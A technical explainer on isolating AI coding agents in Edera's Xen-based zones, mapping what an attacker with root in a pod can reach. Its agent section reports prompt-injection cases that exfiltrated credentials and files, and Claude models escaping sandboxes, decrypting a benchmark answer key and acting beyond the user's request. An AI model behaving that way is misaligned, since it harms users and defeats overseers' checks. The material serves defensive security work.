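# Giving each AI agent its own kernel: Edera zones, what they contain and what they do not

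## Containers, virtual machines and agents run as untrusted code

An Edera zone is a small virtual machine that runs one workload (a program with its files and libraries) on its own Linux kernel. The company Edera sells zones as a replacement for ordinary containers, which all share the kernel of the machine they run on, and advertises them for AI agents, among other uses. An agent that can run commands may run harmful ones, and a separate kernel protects whatever else runs on the same machine from some of that harm. It does not prevent the harm an agent can do with a password or network connection that someone gave it.

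### The kernel and the containers that share it

A kernel is the core program of an operating system. It has full control of the processor, memory and devices, and shares them among the other running programs, or processes. A process cannot open a file or send data over the network directly. It must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel checks the request and either carries it out or rejects it. The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* page describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel".

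What the kernel allows a process to do depends on which user owns it. Root, user number 0, is the administrator, and a root process traditionally bypasses every permission check in the kernel, according to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page. Root still works through system calls, so in principle it has less power than the kernel. On an ordinary machine the difference is small, because root can load new code into the kernel.

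A Linux container is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel restricts using several separate features. Namespaces limit what the processes can see. The Linux manual's *namespaces(7)* page lists eight types, including those for process IDs, mount points (the places where file systems attach), network devices and ports, and user IDs. A process with its own set of namespaces sees the processes, files and network interfaces of its container and none of the host's. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much processor time, memory, network bandwidth and disk traffic the processes can use. Without these limits, one container could use up the resources the others need.

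Capabilities split the power of root into pieces. *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments* (Chandramouli, 2017), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of ping, a small network tool that once had to run as root to open one kind of network connection. With capabilities, ping gets only that power, so an attacker who exploits a bug in it gains much less. Seccomp filters system calls. An administrator can use it to deny a container the calls that load kernel code, reboot the machine or mount file systems.

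A container runtime starts with an image, which contains the program and its libraries. It makes the system calls that create the namespaces and control groups, sets the capabilities and starts the program.

All of these limits are kernel code or data that the kernel keeps, so the containers on a machine stay isolated only as long as that one kernel works correctly. If the kernel has a bug in how it handles a system call that the filter permits, a process that exploits the bug may be able to run its own code with the kernel's privileges. It could then rewrite the namespaces and control groups, which are records in the kernel's memory. It could also access the memory and files of every other container on the machine, however carefully their owners configured them.

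Chandramouli broadly assumes that an attacker exploits a bug in the application or a bad setting, such as a container with full privileges, and goes on to compromise the runtime and the host's kernel. Moore and Zenla (2025), two Edera employees, write in *Goldilocks Isolation*, a paper about the company's product, that container escapes usually include a kernel exploit. Some do not. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) describes a 2024 flaw in runc, a widely used container runtime, that gave a crafted container access to the host's files. A runtime runs on the host, so its mistakes can expose the host even when the kernel is sound.

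### Virtual machines and what they ask you to trust

Each virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles system calls from the programs in that machine. A hypervisor beneath the guest kernels divides the physical computer's processors and memory among the virtual machines and keeps them apart. An attacker who exploits a bug in the guest kernel gains control of that virtual machine, but needs another flaw to get further, either in the hypervisor or in the software that supplies the machine's disks and network.

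A type 1 hypervisor, such as the Xen hypervisor that Edera uses, runs directly on the hardware. A type 2 hypervisor, such as VirtualBox, runs as a process on an ordinary operating system. KVM doesn't fit neatly into either type, because it is a part of Linux that lets the kernel act as the hypervisor. Moore and Zenla object that KVM makes isolation depend on the whole Linux kernel again. That is true, although a virtual machine on KVM reaches the host's kernel through a much narrower interface than a container does.

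Here, the trusted computing base means all the code that must work correctly for isolation to hold. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines the term more broadly as all the mechanisms that enforce a system's security policy, including hardware and firmware. The code is "trusted" in the sense that isolation relies on it, whether or not anyone has shown that it deserves trust. On a container host, the trusted computing base includes the entire shared kernel. If each workload has its own guest kernel, a bug in one guest kernel no longer endangers other workloads, and the trusted computing base shrinks to the hypervisor and the privileged software that creates and serves the virtual machines.

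In a talk on containers and hypervisors reported by LWN, kernel developer James Bottomley argued that hosting companies like virtual machines because the customer, rather than the provider, has to maintain the kernel. Someone who runs agents on their own machines is both provider and customer, so they gain nothing from this shift and still have to patch every guest kernel. Virtual machines do help them on Bottomley's other measure, the amount of shared code through which one tenant could harm all the others. He judged the Linux kernel's exposure on this measure to be large. Giving each agent its own kernel limits the harm from a missed guest kernel patch to one workload, whereas a missed patch in a shared kernel could harm them all.

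### Pods, nodes and the running case

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers across many machines, called nodes. It places containers on nodes in units called pods. Kubernetes' *Pods* defines a pod as a group of one or more containers with shared storage and network resources. Most pods hold a single container. On each node, a service called the kubelet makes sure the pods assigned to that node are running, and a container runtime starts their containers.

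Edera supplies a different runtime, which starts each pod in its own zone. Containers in the same pod share a guest kernel, so only the usual container limits separate them. Different pods have separate kernels but can still reach each other over the network unless a rule forbids it.

The product grew out of krata, an open-source project for launching containers on Xen. Edera's *krata* (2024), the project's repository, has commits from February and March of that year and describes the code as an early version of the Edera hypervisor. In September Edera (2024) announced $5 million from investors and introduced its three founders, Ariadne Conill, Emily Long and Alex Zenla. The announcement also promised to make container escapes "impossible". That promise is advertising, because a hypervisor is also software and can have flaws of its own. By the spring of 2026 Edera was selling a general isolation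 platform for AI agents, untrusted code and anything else a customer considers high-risk. It had announced a version for graphics processors that March and said KVM support would come in the summer.

The owner of a coding agent in one of these pods might give it a copy of a software repository and ask it to update the project's outdated libraries and get the tests to pass. The agent can reach a package mirror, an internal server with copies of public software libraries. It also has an API key, the secret string it uses to call the company that hosts its language model. In Edera's *AI agent sandboxing*, Kubernetes copies the key from its store of secrets into an environment variable of the container, as is usual. By default, every command the agent starts inherits that variable.

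### Why an agent counts as untrusted code

An AI agent is a language model with tools. The model produces text, and the program around it runs some of that text as commands in a shell (the operating system's command line) and returns the output to the model, which produces the next command. Unlike ordinary software, these commands are generated moments before they run, so nobody has read them beforehand. Some of them bring in more code that nobody on the team has read, since installing a library often runs its author's installation script.

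A person could approve each command an agent runs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Some of those approvals were surely right, but a reviewer who approves almost everything and checks less carefully over time is a poor last line of defence.

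An agent can also be attacked through the text it reads. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so anyone who can place text where the agent will find it can try to give it new instructions. This is called prompt injection. In the running example, the text could be in the documentation of a library on the mirror, or in an error message that the library prints. Anthropic reports that on a public benchmark of these attacks, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. The rate was 5–6% when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. The second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can publish a package and keep revising it.

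Malicious instructions can also arrive through the legitimate user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences rely on detecting departures from what the user wants, but these instructions apparently came from the user.

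Even without an attacker, an agent may pursue its task by means its owner did not intend. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a job, search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise the benchmark they were taking and decrypt its answer key. These are anecdotes, not evidence of how often this happens. Rashidi cites a measurement of a milder fault, in which agents took harmless actions beyond what the user had asked for, at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. An automatic check in Claude Code stops about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour before it takes effect.

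Calling the agent untrusted is therefore a design decision and doesn't imply that the model is malicious. Rashidi argues that even a well-behaved model can do damage if nothing around it limits its actions, while a hijacked one achieves nothing if the system refuses the action. The limits should therefore hold in both cases. Moore and Zenla similarly assume that an attacker has root inside the zone and can make any system call there. This assumption suits agents well, because an agent that installs system packages often has a legitimate need for root.

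### Breaking the boundary and using what was granted

Whether the agent in the pod can break the boundary around it is a separate question from what it can do without breaking it.

In an escape, the agent, or an attacker who has taken it over, defeats the container or virtual machine and gains control or data outside it. If a library from a package mirror contains a working exploit for the Linux kernel, running it in an ordinary container may give the attacker control of the whole node and every pod on it. In a zone, the same exploit gives the attacker control of the guest kernel, which runs only the pod the attacker already had.

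The second question is about access that somebody granted. The owner gave the agent the key, so a hostile library can also use it to run up a bill. The library can alter the repository's source code so that the tests pass but whoever merges the change also merges a back door. If the mirror accepts uploads from the pod, the library can try to poison a package that other teams install. A zone would not stop any of this, because none of it involves a flaw in the kernel or the hypervisor.

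Something similar has happened in a product with a strong boundary. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran commands inside a full virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own programming interface, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher reported that a document with hidden instructions, placed in the user's folder, could make the agent upload the user's other files to an Anthropic account belonging to the attacker. The upload went through because the address was approved; the virtual machine's isolation did not fail. Anthropic says that the hypervisors in its products have been dependable and that the filter it built itself was what failed. This is one company's account of its own systems, but the running case has the same weakness, because the pod must be able to reach the company that hosts the model, and a service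 that accepts requests may also accept files.

The blast radius of a workload is everything that an attacker can read, change or stop after taking it over. Edera claims that a compromised agent "can't affect anything outside its zone". Later on the same page, it more accurately says that a zone does not stop an agent from using any valid credentials it has, contacting any address it is allowed to contact, or keeping whatever data it was given. Moore and Zenla's threat model is also narrower than the claim. In it, an attacker succeeds only by getting into another zone, the hypervisor or the privileged zone that manages the rest, or by observing what runs in other zones. An attacker who stays inside the pod and uses its API key does not meet those conditions.

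The strength of an agent's isolation does not by itself determine how much damage the agent can do. An agent in a plain container is weakly isolated, but if the machine has no other workloads, secrets or network access, the agent would gain little by escaping. A zone provides much stronger isolation, but an agent that has a key to the production database can delete the database without leaving the zone.

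## How an Edera zone is built and started

To run the coding agent in a zone, its owner adds one line, `runtimeClassName: edera`, to the pod's specification. Kubernetes uses this field to choose the runtime that starts the pod. The agent's container image doesn't change, but the steps between the request and a running process change substantially, and some of them run on the host before any boundary exists.

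### From the request to a running process

An Edera node boots Xen before Linux. Xen runs either on bare hardware or inside a cloud provider's virtual machine, and it starts one privileged virtual machine. In Xen, any virtual machine is called a domain, and this first one is Dom0, or the control domain. Moore and Zenla call it the root hardened zone. It runs the node's usual operating system, so an administrator who logs in sees a normal Linux server. The kubelet and Edera's own services also run there. The most important of these services is protect-daemon, which creates and removes zones.

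When the owner submits the pod, the Kubernetes API server stores the specification and the scheduler picks a node. The kubelet on that node then sends the runtime a request to start the pod through the Container Runtime Interface (CRI), a standard set of calls. In Moore and Zenla's design, a service named protect-cri receives these calls and turns them into requests to protect-daemon. In new installations, according to Edera's September 2026 release notes, *v1.12.0*, the kubelet instead calls containerd, a widely used container manager, and containerd calls a small adapter program, or shim, that Edera supplies. Upgraded nodes keep the older route, so two nodes on the same version may start pods differently.

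Before the agent can start, Edera fetches its container image and unpacks it on the host. The image comes from outside, so a malicious one can exploit flaws in this step before any of its code runs. Edera's August 2026 release notes, *v1.11.0*, list a fix for one such flaw, which let an image point outside its own directory. Version 1.12 can move the fetching and packing into separate processes with few permissions if the administrator turns on a feature flag. Edera did not mention that condition when it announced the release.

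protect-daemon writes a Xen configuration for the new domain, with its memory, virtual processors and devices, and has Xen create it. The guest kernel comes in the same packaging format as a container image, so an operator can select and update kernels much as they do containers. Edera's *technical overview* lists the contents: the Linux kernel, its boot parameters and configuration, and an archive of kernel modules. A small start-up file system goes in with it and holds three programs. `/init` prepares the zone, `styrolite` is a container runtime, and `zone` manages containers and exchanges messages with the host.

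Once the guest kernel has booted, protect-daemon sends the zone its host name, network settings and a random-number seed, then the workload's specification. The specification contains the image, the command and the environment variables, according to Edera's component guide. In the running example, those variables include the agent's API key. Styrolite reads the specification, sets up an ordinary Linux container inside the zone and starts the agent in it as process 1. Edera estimates that the whole sequence takes a second or two.

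Edera's *Architecture Overview*, a customer training page, describes Styrolite in one place as the host service that handles requests from the kubelet and in another as a runtime inside the zone. The second description matches the start-up files. The page also puts a zone's memory overhead at about 10 MB, whereas the component guide gives a measured 64 MiB, nearly all of it for the guest kernel. The measured figure is safer for planning.

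A process from the start-up file system keeps running after the agent has started and reports events in the zone to the control domain. Moore and Zenla call this process init. If someone disables init, the control domain treats the zone as unresponsive and removes it. Edera also measures the zone's processor use, memory use and network traffic from outside. These outside measurements are more trustworthy for detecting an attack, because an attacker with root in the zone may be able to keep init running and falsify its reports.

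### How Xen keeps the zones' memory apart

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses using page tables. These tables are lists in memory that map small blocks of virtual addresses, called pages, to physical ones. A program cannot access memory that its page tables do not map. On an ordinary machine, the kernel writes the tables. A guest kernel cannot be allowed to write them freely, because it could then map another zone's memory and read it.

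Edera can run a zone in either of two Xen modes, which deal with this problem differently. The older mode, paravirtualization (PV), needs no special support from the processor. An x86 processor has four privilege levels, or rings. A kernel normally runs in ring 0, where it can execute any instruction, and programs run in ring 3. In PV mode Xen runs in ring 0, and the guest kernel runs in ring 1 on 32-bit x86 or ring 3 on 64-bit x86. On a modern 64-bit machine, the guest kernel therefore runs in the same ring as the programs it controls. Xen separates the kernel from its programs by giving them different page tables and switching between the two at each system call.

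The guest kernel can read its page tables but cannot write to them. To change a mapping, it makes a hypercall, a request to the Xen hypervisor, which checks the change before applying it. Suppose the agent's zone owns physical pages 1,000 to 1,999, and an attacker who controls its kernel asks to map page 5,000. Xen rejects the request because that page belongs to another zone. Xen must also reject any mapping that would let the guest write to a page table directly, because the guest could then bypass the check.

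The newer mode, PVH, uses the virtualization extensions in Intel and AMD processors (VT-x and AMD-V). The guest kernel runs in ring 0 of a restricted guest mode and writes its own page tables. The processor then translates the addresses from those tables into physical addresses, using a second set of tables that only Xen can write. The attacker's kernel can put page 5,000 in its own table, but the second table maps that number to a page the zone owns or to nothing. Xen therefore no longer has to inspect every change the guest makes to its page tables.

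PV remains the usual mode. Edera's *Security reference architecture* calls it "Edera's mode". In the release after 1.6.0, PVH was still in beta and ignored the resource settings in Kubernetes manifests. Version 1.12 speeds up the start of PVH zones and fixes a boot failure on some PVH hosts. The reason for preferring PV is mostly commercial. Most cloud machines are already virtual machines, and many don't give customers access to the processor's virtualization extensions. Moore and Zenla estimate that a bare-metal machine at Amazon costs more than $4 an hour, compared with less than a cent for the smallest virtual one.

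When one zone ends, Xen can give its memory pages to another, but the pages have to be erased first. Edera's notes for version 1.11 include a fix for code that wrongly assumed newly assigned pages would contain only zeros, though they report no case of one zone reading another's data. Zones that run the same guest kernel can also deliberately share a single read-only copy of it, which saves memory without letting any zone alter the kernel.

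### What "hardware-enforced" means

Edera's *Zone security model* describes the edge of a zone as a "hardware-enforced boundary". In PV mode, this is true in the limited sense that the processor blocks privileged instructions outside ring 0 and blocks access to any address that the current page tables do not map. Linux uses the same two features to separate ordinary processes, including those in containers, so they do not show that a zone is stronger than a container.

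The processor enforces rules that Xen's software writes. If a bug in Xen's check lets the agent's zone map page 5,000, the processor will allow access to that page. In PVH mode the processor does more of the work, because its second translation applies to everything the guest kernel does with its own tables, but Xen still fills in the second set of tables and handles hypercalls. Isolation in both modes therefore depends on correct software, which Edera patches regularly. Edera's point release *v1.12.1* updated Xen for three security advisories, which are the Xen project's notices of flaws.

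A zone's advantage is that Xen, a much smaller program than the Linux kernel, writes the rules. Edera counts about 360,000 lines of code in Xen and 27 million in the Linux kernel. Line count is a crude measure of risk, but a gap that large matters, and PVH reduces how much of Xen's code must handle memory correctly. "Hypervisor-enforced" would be a more accurate label for a PV zone.

### What crosses the boundary

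A zone must exchange data with the outside to load its program or call a language model. Most of these exchanges work like a disk read. The guest kernel has a disk driver called a front end, which controls no hardware. It writes a request into a page of its own memory and uses a grant table to give one other domain, usually the control domain, access to that page. Then it signals that domain over an event channel, which works like a device interrupt. A matching driver there, called the back end, reads the request, fetches the data and signals back. The two drivers have already found each other through xenstore, a small database of device settings. EVE, an operating system for edge computers that supports several hypervisors, also pairs front ends with back ends on Xen.

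| Interface | Purpose | What handles the zone's input |
|---|---|---|
| Hypercalls | Page-table changes and other privileged operations | Xen |
| Grant tables | Sharing chosen pages of memory with one other domain | Xen |
| Event channels | Signalling that data is waiting | Xen |
| Xenstore | Settings and state of devices | A store service outside the zone |
| Inter-domain messaging (IDM) | Start-up data, workload specifications, commands, logs and console output | protect-daemon |
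| Network back end | Packets | The control domain's network stack, or an optional Edera service |
| Disk back end | Blocks of storage | Kernel modules in the control domain |
| 9p file sharing | Files and directories from the host | Edera's storage service |
| Passed-through devices | Direct use of a GPU or network card | The device itself |

Edera contradicts this list in a March 2026 copy of its security-model page, which says that inter-domain messaging is the only communication channel between a zone and the host, and that the two share no file system. In its security reference architecture, Edera tells operators to monitor xenstore writes, 9p operations, hypercalls and grant tables, all of which a zone can use to affect something outside itself. The release notes from August and September 2026 confirm that xenstore and 9p are still in use. The security-model page itself also says that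 a zone can mount host directories if configured to.

The shorter claim makes sense if it refers only to management, because IDM is the only channel on which protect-daemon and the zone exchange commands and status reports. Even then, IDM depends on the grant table, which governs the shared memory that carries its messages. The longer list is better for assessing the boundary, because a flaw in any item on it could matter.

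Each interface carries input that an attacker can choose. With IDM, the zone sends structured messages to a privileged service, and one possible attack is to send too many. Version 1.11 limited the memory each zone's requests can use in protect-daemon. It also corrected xenstore permissions that some zones had not received properly, and added a version of the xenstore service written in Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. The component guide still names the earlier OCaml service.

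Edera's *Zone networking (standalone, no Kubernetes)* describes a virtual cable between the zone and the host. When a zone starts, a new interface appears on the host, and a route sends the zone's traffic through it into the host's network stack. In Kubernetes, the cluster's ordinary network plug-in connects the zone. Moore and Zenla write that every packet passes through an Edera service, protect-network, which can monitor it. In version 1.11, Edera added a dedicated network back end written in Rust, but an administrator has to enable it. Otherwise, Linux code in the control domain handles packets that a hostile guest kernel may have built.

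File sharing has needed the most fixes. The storage service uses 9p, a protocol for sharing files between machines, to show host directories to a zone. Kubernetes relies on such directories to deliver configuration files and secrets, and by default every pod receives a Kubernetes access token this way. Edera allows only regular files, directories and symbolic links through. Edera 1.11 fixed several faults, including one that let a guest redirect a mount to an unintended host path, one that exposed sensitive host paths to unprivileged workloads, and one in how the service made a volume read-only. These faults arose in a service outside the zone, rather than in Xen, because the service sometimes misinterpreted names and paths that the guest could influence.

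The agent's container settings partly determine how easily it can use these interfaces. According to the security reference architecture, a privileged container can open the Xen devices in its zone and try hypercalls and grants itself, but an ordinary container cannot. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel gets this access whatever the container's settings.

### Passed-through GPUs

The coding agent doesn't need a GPU because another company hosts its model, but a pod that runs a model itself usually does. LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI* explains the common method, passthrough, in which a virtual machine bypasses the host's operating system and uses the physical card directly. This is nearly as fast as using the card without virtualization. Edera's *v1.9.0* introduced preliminary support for NVIDIA GPUs in Kubernetes zones, and 1.12 extended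 passthrough to pods that start through the containerd shim.

A GPU can read and write main memory on its own, which is called direct memory access (DMA). These accesses bypass the processor's page tables, so Xen's checks in PV mode and the second translation in PVH do not restrict them. A separate unit, the IOMMU, provides the protection by translating addresses for devices, as page tables do for programs. Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* (2026) describes how another hypervisor, NOVA, uses the IOMMU to limit each device to the pages of the virtual machine it serves. The IOMMU aborts any other access. Harold Byun, who runs the company that develops NOVA, told Help Net Security that without an IOMMU, a compromised device driver can read or overwrite arbitrary memory.

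This applies to a zone, where the attacker in the threat model has root and therefore controls the driver. Edera's training page lists the IOMMU among its hardware protections. An operator who passes a GPU to an untrusted pod should confirm that the node has an IOMMU and that it is enabled.

Edera can also put a device's driver in its own zone, called a driver zone, and let other zones attach to it, which avoids giving the card to each workload. A compromised driver then doesn't compromise the host. But several workloads may attach to the same driver zone, and an attacker who takes it over could interfere with the work that all of them send to the card. In 2025 Moore and Zenla still listed the isolation of GPU drivers as future work.

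A smaller problem arises when an administrator passes a network card through to a zone: protect-network does nothing, and the administrator has to manage the wiring. Edera cannot see the packets, so any monitoring or filtering that relies on its network service stops working for that zone.

### The control domain and the plan to split it

The control domain has great power over every zone on the node. It loads the guest kernels, so whoever controls it can load a modified one. It supplies the seed for each zone's random numbers, from which the zone may derive encryption keys. It normally carries each zone's packets and disk blocks, and it stores the files that pods mount from the host, in plain text, under a single directory. A debugging command there prints every message sent over IDM, which in the running case would include the specification with the agent's API key.

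Edera's documents conflict on how much power the control domain has over zones. Edera's *KVM architecture* says that under Xen even the control domain cannot access memory that nobody granted to it, and that the host kernel cannot violate a zone's isolation. Edera's security reference architecture warns that a compromise of the control domain's kernel affects all zones. The warning is more reliable, because some domain has to be able to fill a new zone's memory before the zone's own kernel runs. According to the notes for 1.12, Edera does this with a hypercall that copies data in. A domain that chooses which kernel a zone runs can defeat the zone's isolation without exploiting a flaw.

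The trusted computing base of a Xen-based zone still contains a Linux kernel. Moore and Zenla wanted to take the kernel out of it, and they removed the one that serves the workload's system calls. The comparison of 360,000 lines with 27 million leaves out the Linux kernel in the control domain. This omission matters less than it seems to, because a zone cannot make system calls to that kernel. It can reach the network and disk back ends and the code behind them, which are a small part of the kernel.

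Ordinary containers on the same node have no such restriction. Moore and Zenla's protect-cri can leave some pods to containerd, and those pods run on the control domain's kernel. An attacker with a kernel exploit in one of them could take over the control domain, and with it every zone on the node, including the agent's. Many nodes probably have a few of these containers, since some node services need the host's network and Edera refuses to run pods that ask for it.

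Edera's *Disaggregated Kubernetes*, published in October 2026, describes a design that divides power among separate trust domains, one each for Kubernetes, networking and storage. The hypervisor controls what passes between them. The storage back end can use only the memory pages that a zone has granted for a transfer. An attacker who exploited a bug in the back end would gain control of the storage service but could not reach the rest of the zone's memory or the network service.

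The second part of Edera's plan is to replace broad access to protect-daemon with object capabilities, which are unrelated to the Linux capabilities that divide up root's privileges. An object capability is a reference that lets its holder perform one kind of operation on one thing, and a program without the reference can't request that operation. Edera's example is SPIRE, a system that issues cryptographic identities to workloads. The first version of Edera's SPIRE integration gave SPIRE's zone access to the daemon's whole control interface. With a capability, the SPIRE agent can request only its own zone's identity. It can't pose as another zone, because protect-daemon can identify the zone at the other end of the channel.

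Much of this was not yet the default in autumn 2026. Object capabilities, the separate network back end and SPIRE support each needed a feature flag. According to the component guide, storage still relied on kernel modules in the control domain, and Edera described Kubernetes as "moving toward" the new model. One change did reach ordinary installations in version 1.12: the privileged container that Edera's Kubernetes installer used to keep running on every node now sets up the host and exits.

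Even a complete division would leave each part with some power. An attacker who controls the storage service can read the blocks that a zone stores unencrypted and change program files that the zone will later run. The domain that creates zones will still choose their kernels. Division would help because a bug in the code that parses packets or file names, which zones can attack directly, would no longer let an attacker take over the control domain.

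### The KVM back end

Until 2026 every Edera zone ran on Xen. The company then added a second back end that uses KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, for customers who run KVM and do not want to replace it. Edera classes KVM support as Early Access, which means it is not for production use and has not completed the company's security review. In August 2026 Edera still recommended Xen and kept it as the default.

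On KVM, each zone runs inside a Cloud Hypervisor process on the host, which sets up the virtual machine and its devices. There is no control domain and no separate program beneath Linux. Another process, virtiofsd, serves each directory the zone shares with the host. Both processes run only on KVM. The processor translates the guest's memory addresses twice, as in PVH, so KVM always needs the virtualization extensions. In the cloud, that means renting a bare-metal machine or one that allows virtual machines inside virtual machines. Edera says this nesting reduces performance.

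The main difference is that the hypervisor writes the second set of tables on Xen, while the host's Linux kernel writes them on KVM. On KVM, the host kernel also allocates the zone's memory, schedules its processors and assigns its devices. A flaw in any of that code can let an attacker escape a zone, and a flaw anywhere in the host kernel that gives an attacker kernel privileges also gives them control of every zone. This puts the host kernel back in the trusted computing base, which is the objection Moore and Zenla raised against other KVM-based products.

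Edera nevertheless promises identical guarantees on both back ends. Its comparison page lists a dedicated kernel, isolated memory and separate devices for each, which is a fair list of features. But according to the same page, the hypervisor enforces isolation on Xen, while the host kernel and Edera's own runtime enforce it on KVM, so the guarantees depend on more code on KVM. In its installation instructions, Edera also tells customers who want "hypervisor-enforced isolation guarantees" to use Xen.

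The contrast can be overstated, because the control domain on a Xen node also runs Linux, and an attacker who takes over that domain gets every zone too. Xen's advantage is that the Linux in its control domain neither decides which memory a guest may use nor handles the guest's hypercalls. An attacker inside a guest has to find a fault in Xen, or in the limited part of Linux and Edera's services that handles the guest's packets, disk requests and files. That advantage will grow if Edera moves those services out of the control domain.

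The KVM back end is also less complete. Before version 1.12, restarting protect-daemon killed the running zones. On KVM, Edera still can't adjust a zone's memory while it runs, and it doesn't support NUMA, the arrangement of memory on large servers with several processors. Device passthrough is no longer listed among the missing features in version 1.12. However, only the KVM back end can start a zone from an ordinary virtual machine's disk image, as Edera's *VM-image zones* explains.

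When protect-daemon starts, it tries the Xen back end first, then KVM if Xen fails. It has no setting for choosing between them, so an operator who needs the Xen boundary has to check which hypervisor the node booted.

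## Working out what root inside the workload can reach

What an attacker can reach through a compromised coding agent depends on the runtime and on the pod's settings, neighbours and credentials, so the agent's owner has to work it out for each deployment. The method is to assume that the attacker already has full control inside the pod, list what they can reach without exploiting any further flaw, and then work out what each further flaw would add.

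### What to assume about the attacker

A good starting point is Moore and Zenla's threat model, in which the attacker has root in the zone and can make any system call. This model is useful even for an agent that runs as an ordinary user, because flaws that turn an ordinary Linux user into root keep appearing. One that researchers published in 2026 worked on almost every mainstream distribution. An inventory that relies on the agent not being root can become wrong as soon as another such flaw is found.

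The threat model excludes supply-chain attacks on the hypervisor or the control domain, attacks that need physical access to the machine, and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as timing or heat. Moore and Zenla call side channels unavoidable on shared infrastructure. Edera says they remain a risk between tenants of one node and suggests separate node pools as one remedy. An owner should include side channels in the threat model if other pods on the node hold something as valuable as a signing key.

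Edera trusts the operator who installs the product and approves pod specifications, and distrusts the running workload. It assigns no fixed level of trust to the person who writes the workload's code and deployment templates. A coding agent runs as an untrusted workload, but it can also take on that person's role. If the repository it edits contains the template for its own pod, a hostile library could add a mount of the host's file system to the template. If a reviewer then merges the change and no policy blocks it, the next deployment gives the agent the host's files. This can happen without anyone breaking the zone's boundary, because Edera carries out whatever configuration it receives.

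### Root in a container and control of a kernel

The kernel still limits what root can do in an ordinary container, and those limits differ from one container to the next. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes a 2026 flaw discovered by an AI system that the security company XBOW built. An attacker can use the flaw only with the network administration capability, which many privileged containers have. Root in one of those containers needed only this flaw to reach the kernel.

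An attacker who controls the shared kernel has no such limits and can access every container on the node, the programs that manage them, and the node's own keys.

An attacker who controls a guest kernel has the same complete power, but only inside its zone. They can ignore the zone's namespaces and system-call filters and send any input to the hypervisor's interfaces. Outside the zone, the attacker can do only what those interfaces, the network and the pod's configuration allow.

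For a zone, it is safest to treat root in the container as equivalent to control of the guest kernel. A single Linux flaw can give container root that control, and people buy zones because they expect such flaws. Limits inside the zone are still worth having because they make the hypervisor harder to attack, but they don't justify leaving anything off the list of what root can reach.

### The inventory

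The table compares what an attacker can reach at each level of control, assuming the attacker has no working exploit against the hypervisor or the host programs that serve the zone.

| Target | Root in an ordinary container | Control of the shared kernel | Control of a zone's guest kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own files and memory | Most of them | All | All |
| Other containers in the same pod | Their shared network and volumes | Everything | Everything |
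| The node's processes and disks | Only what the configuration exposes | Everything | Only what the configuration exposes |
| Other pods' memory and mounted secrets | None | All those on the node | None |
| The node's Kubernetes identity | No | Yes | No |
| Network services | Those the pod may contact | Those the node or any pod on it may contact | Those the pod may contact |
| Accounts opened by credentials | Those of the agent's container | Those of every pod on the node | Those of every container in the pod |

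The main benefit of a zone is that an attacker with a Linux kernel exploit inside it can reach only about as much outside the pod as an attacker without an exploit in an ordinary container. A zone does not change the agent's own access to the network and credentials, as the network and credential rows show.

The node's Kubernetes identity can extend the damage beyond the node. The kubelet uses its own credential to talk to the Kubernetes API server. According to Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*, that credential lets the kubelet read the secrets, configuration and storage records of the pods on its node, and read the cluster's list of services and pods. It also lets the kubelet change the records of nodes and pods. An optional check called NodeRestriction limits these changes to the kubelet's own node and the pods on it. Without that check, an attacker who steals one kubelet's credential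 may be able to tamper with the records of other nodes. By default, more recent versions of Kubernetes also prevent a kubelet from reading other nodes' records.

Edera runs the kubelet in the control domain, so an attacker who controls a guest kernel cannot read the kubelet's credential from memory. A `hostPath` volume, which mounts a host directory into a pod, can undo this protection. Datadog Security Labs warns that an attacker who can create such mounts freely can read the secret volumes of every other container on the node, and Edera supports these mounts in zones. An owner who finds one in the agent's specification should move the agent from the last column of the table towards the middle one. How far depends on the directory and whether the pod can write to it.

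The network row is often longer than people expect because, by default, a zone can contact other pods, services on the node and the internet. One of the node's services is the kubelet's interface, which can list pods, return their logs and run commands in them. An attacker in a zone can't read the kubelet's memory but may be able to send it requests, leaving the kubelet's authentication as the only protection. Cloud machines also have a metadata service at an internal address, which often supplies temporary credentials for the cloud account. Zones can reach it unless the operator or cloud provider prevents this. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* advises that a cluster whose tenants run untrusted code will probably need strict network policies as well as sandboxed pods, which independently supports treating network access and sandboxing as separate jobs. A later section covers the network rules.

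Each credential requires another inventory, this time of what it allows on the system that accepts it. In the running case, the owner would check what the model company's API key can do besides run the model, and which branches the agent can push to. The Kubernetes token that pods receive by default also needs checking. If it allows creating pods with host mounts, an attacker can use it to create a pod with access to the host's files, which is effectively an escape.

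The inventory should also include what the attacker can stop. Edera's *Multi-Tenant Isolation* points out that a kernel crash on an ordinary node takes down every container there, whereas a kernel crash in a zone takes down only that zone. This limit follows from the design and doesn't depend on how well the hypervisor resists attack. Crashing a kernel takes less skill than taking control of it, so zones may contain crashes more often than they contain takeovers.

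### A helper container falls with the agent

Many pods contain helper containers, called sidecars, that support the main program. Kubernetes' *Sidecar Containers* explains that sidecars always share the main container's network and can share its files. A careful owner might put the model company's API key in a sidecar that adds the key to each request, so the agent can use the model without seeing the key.

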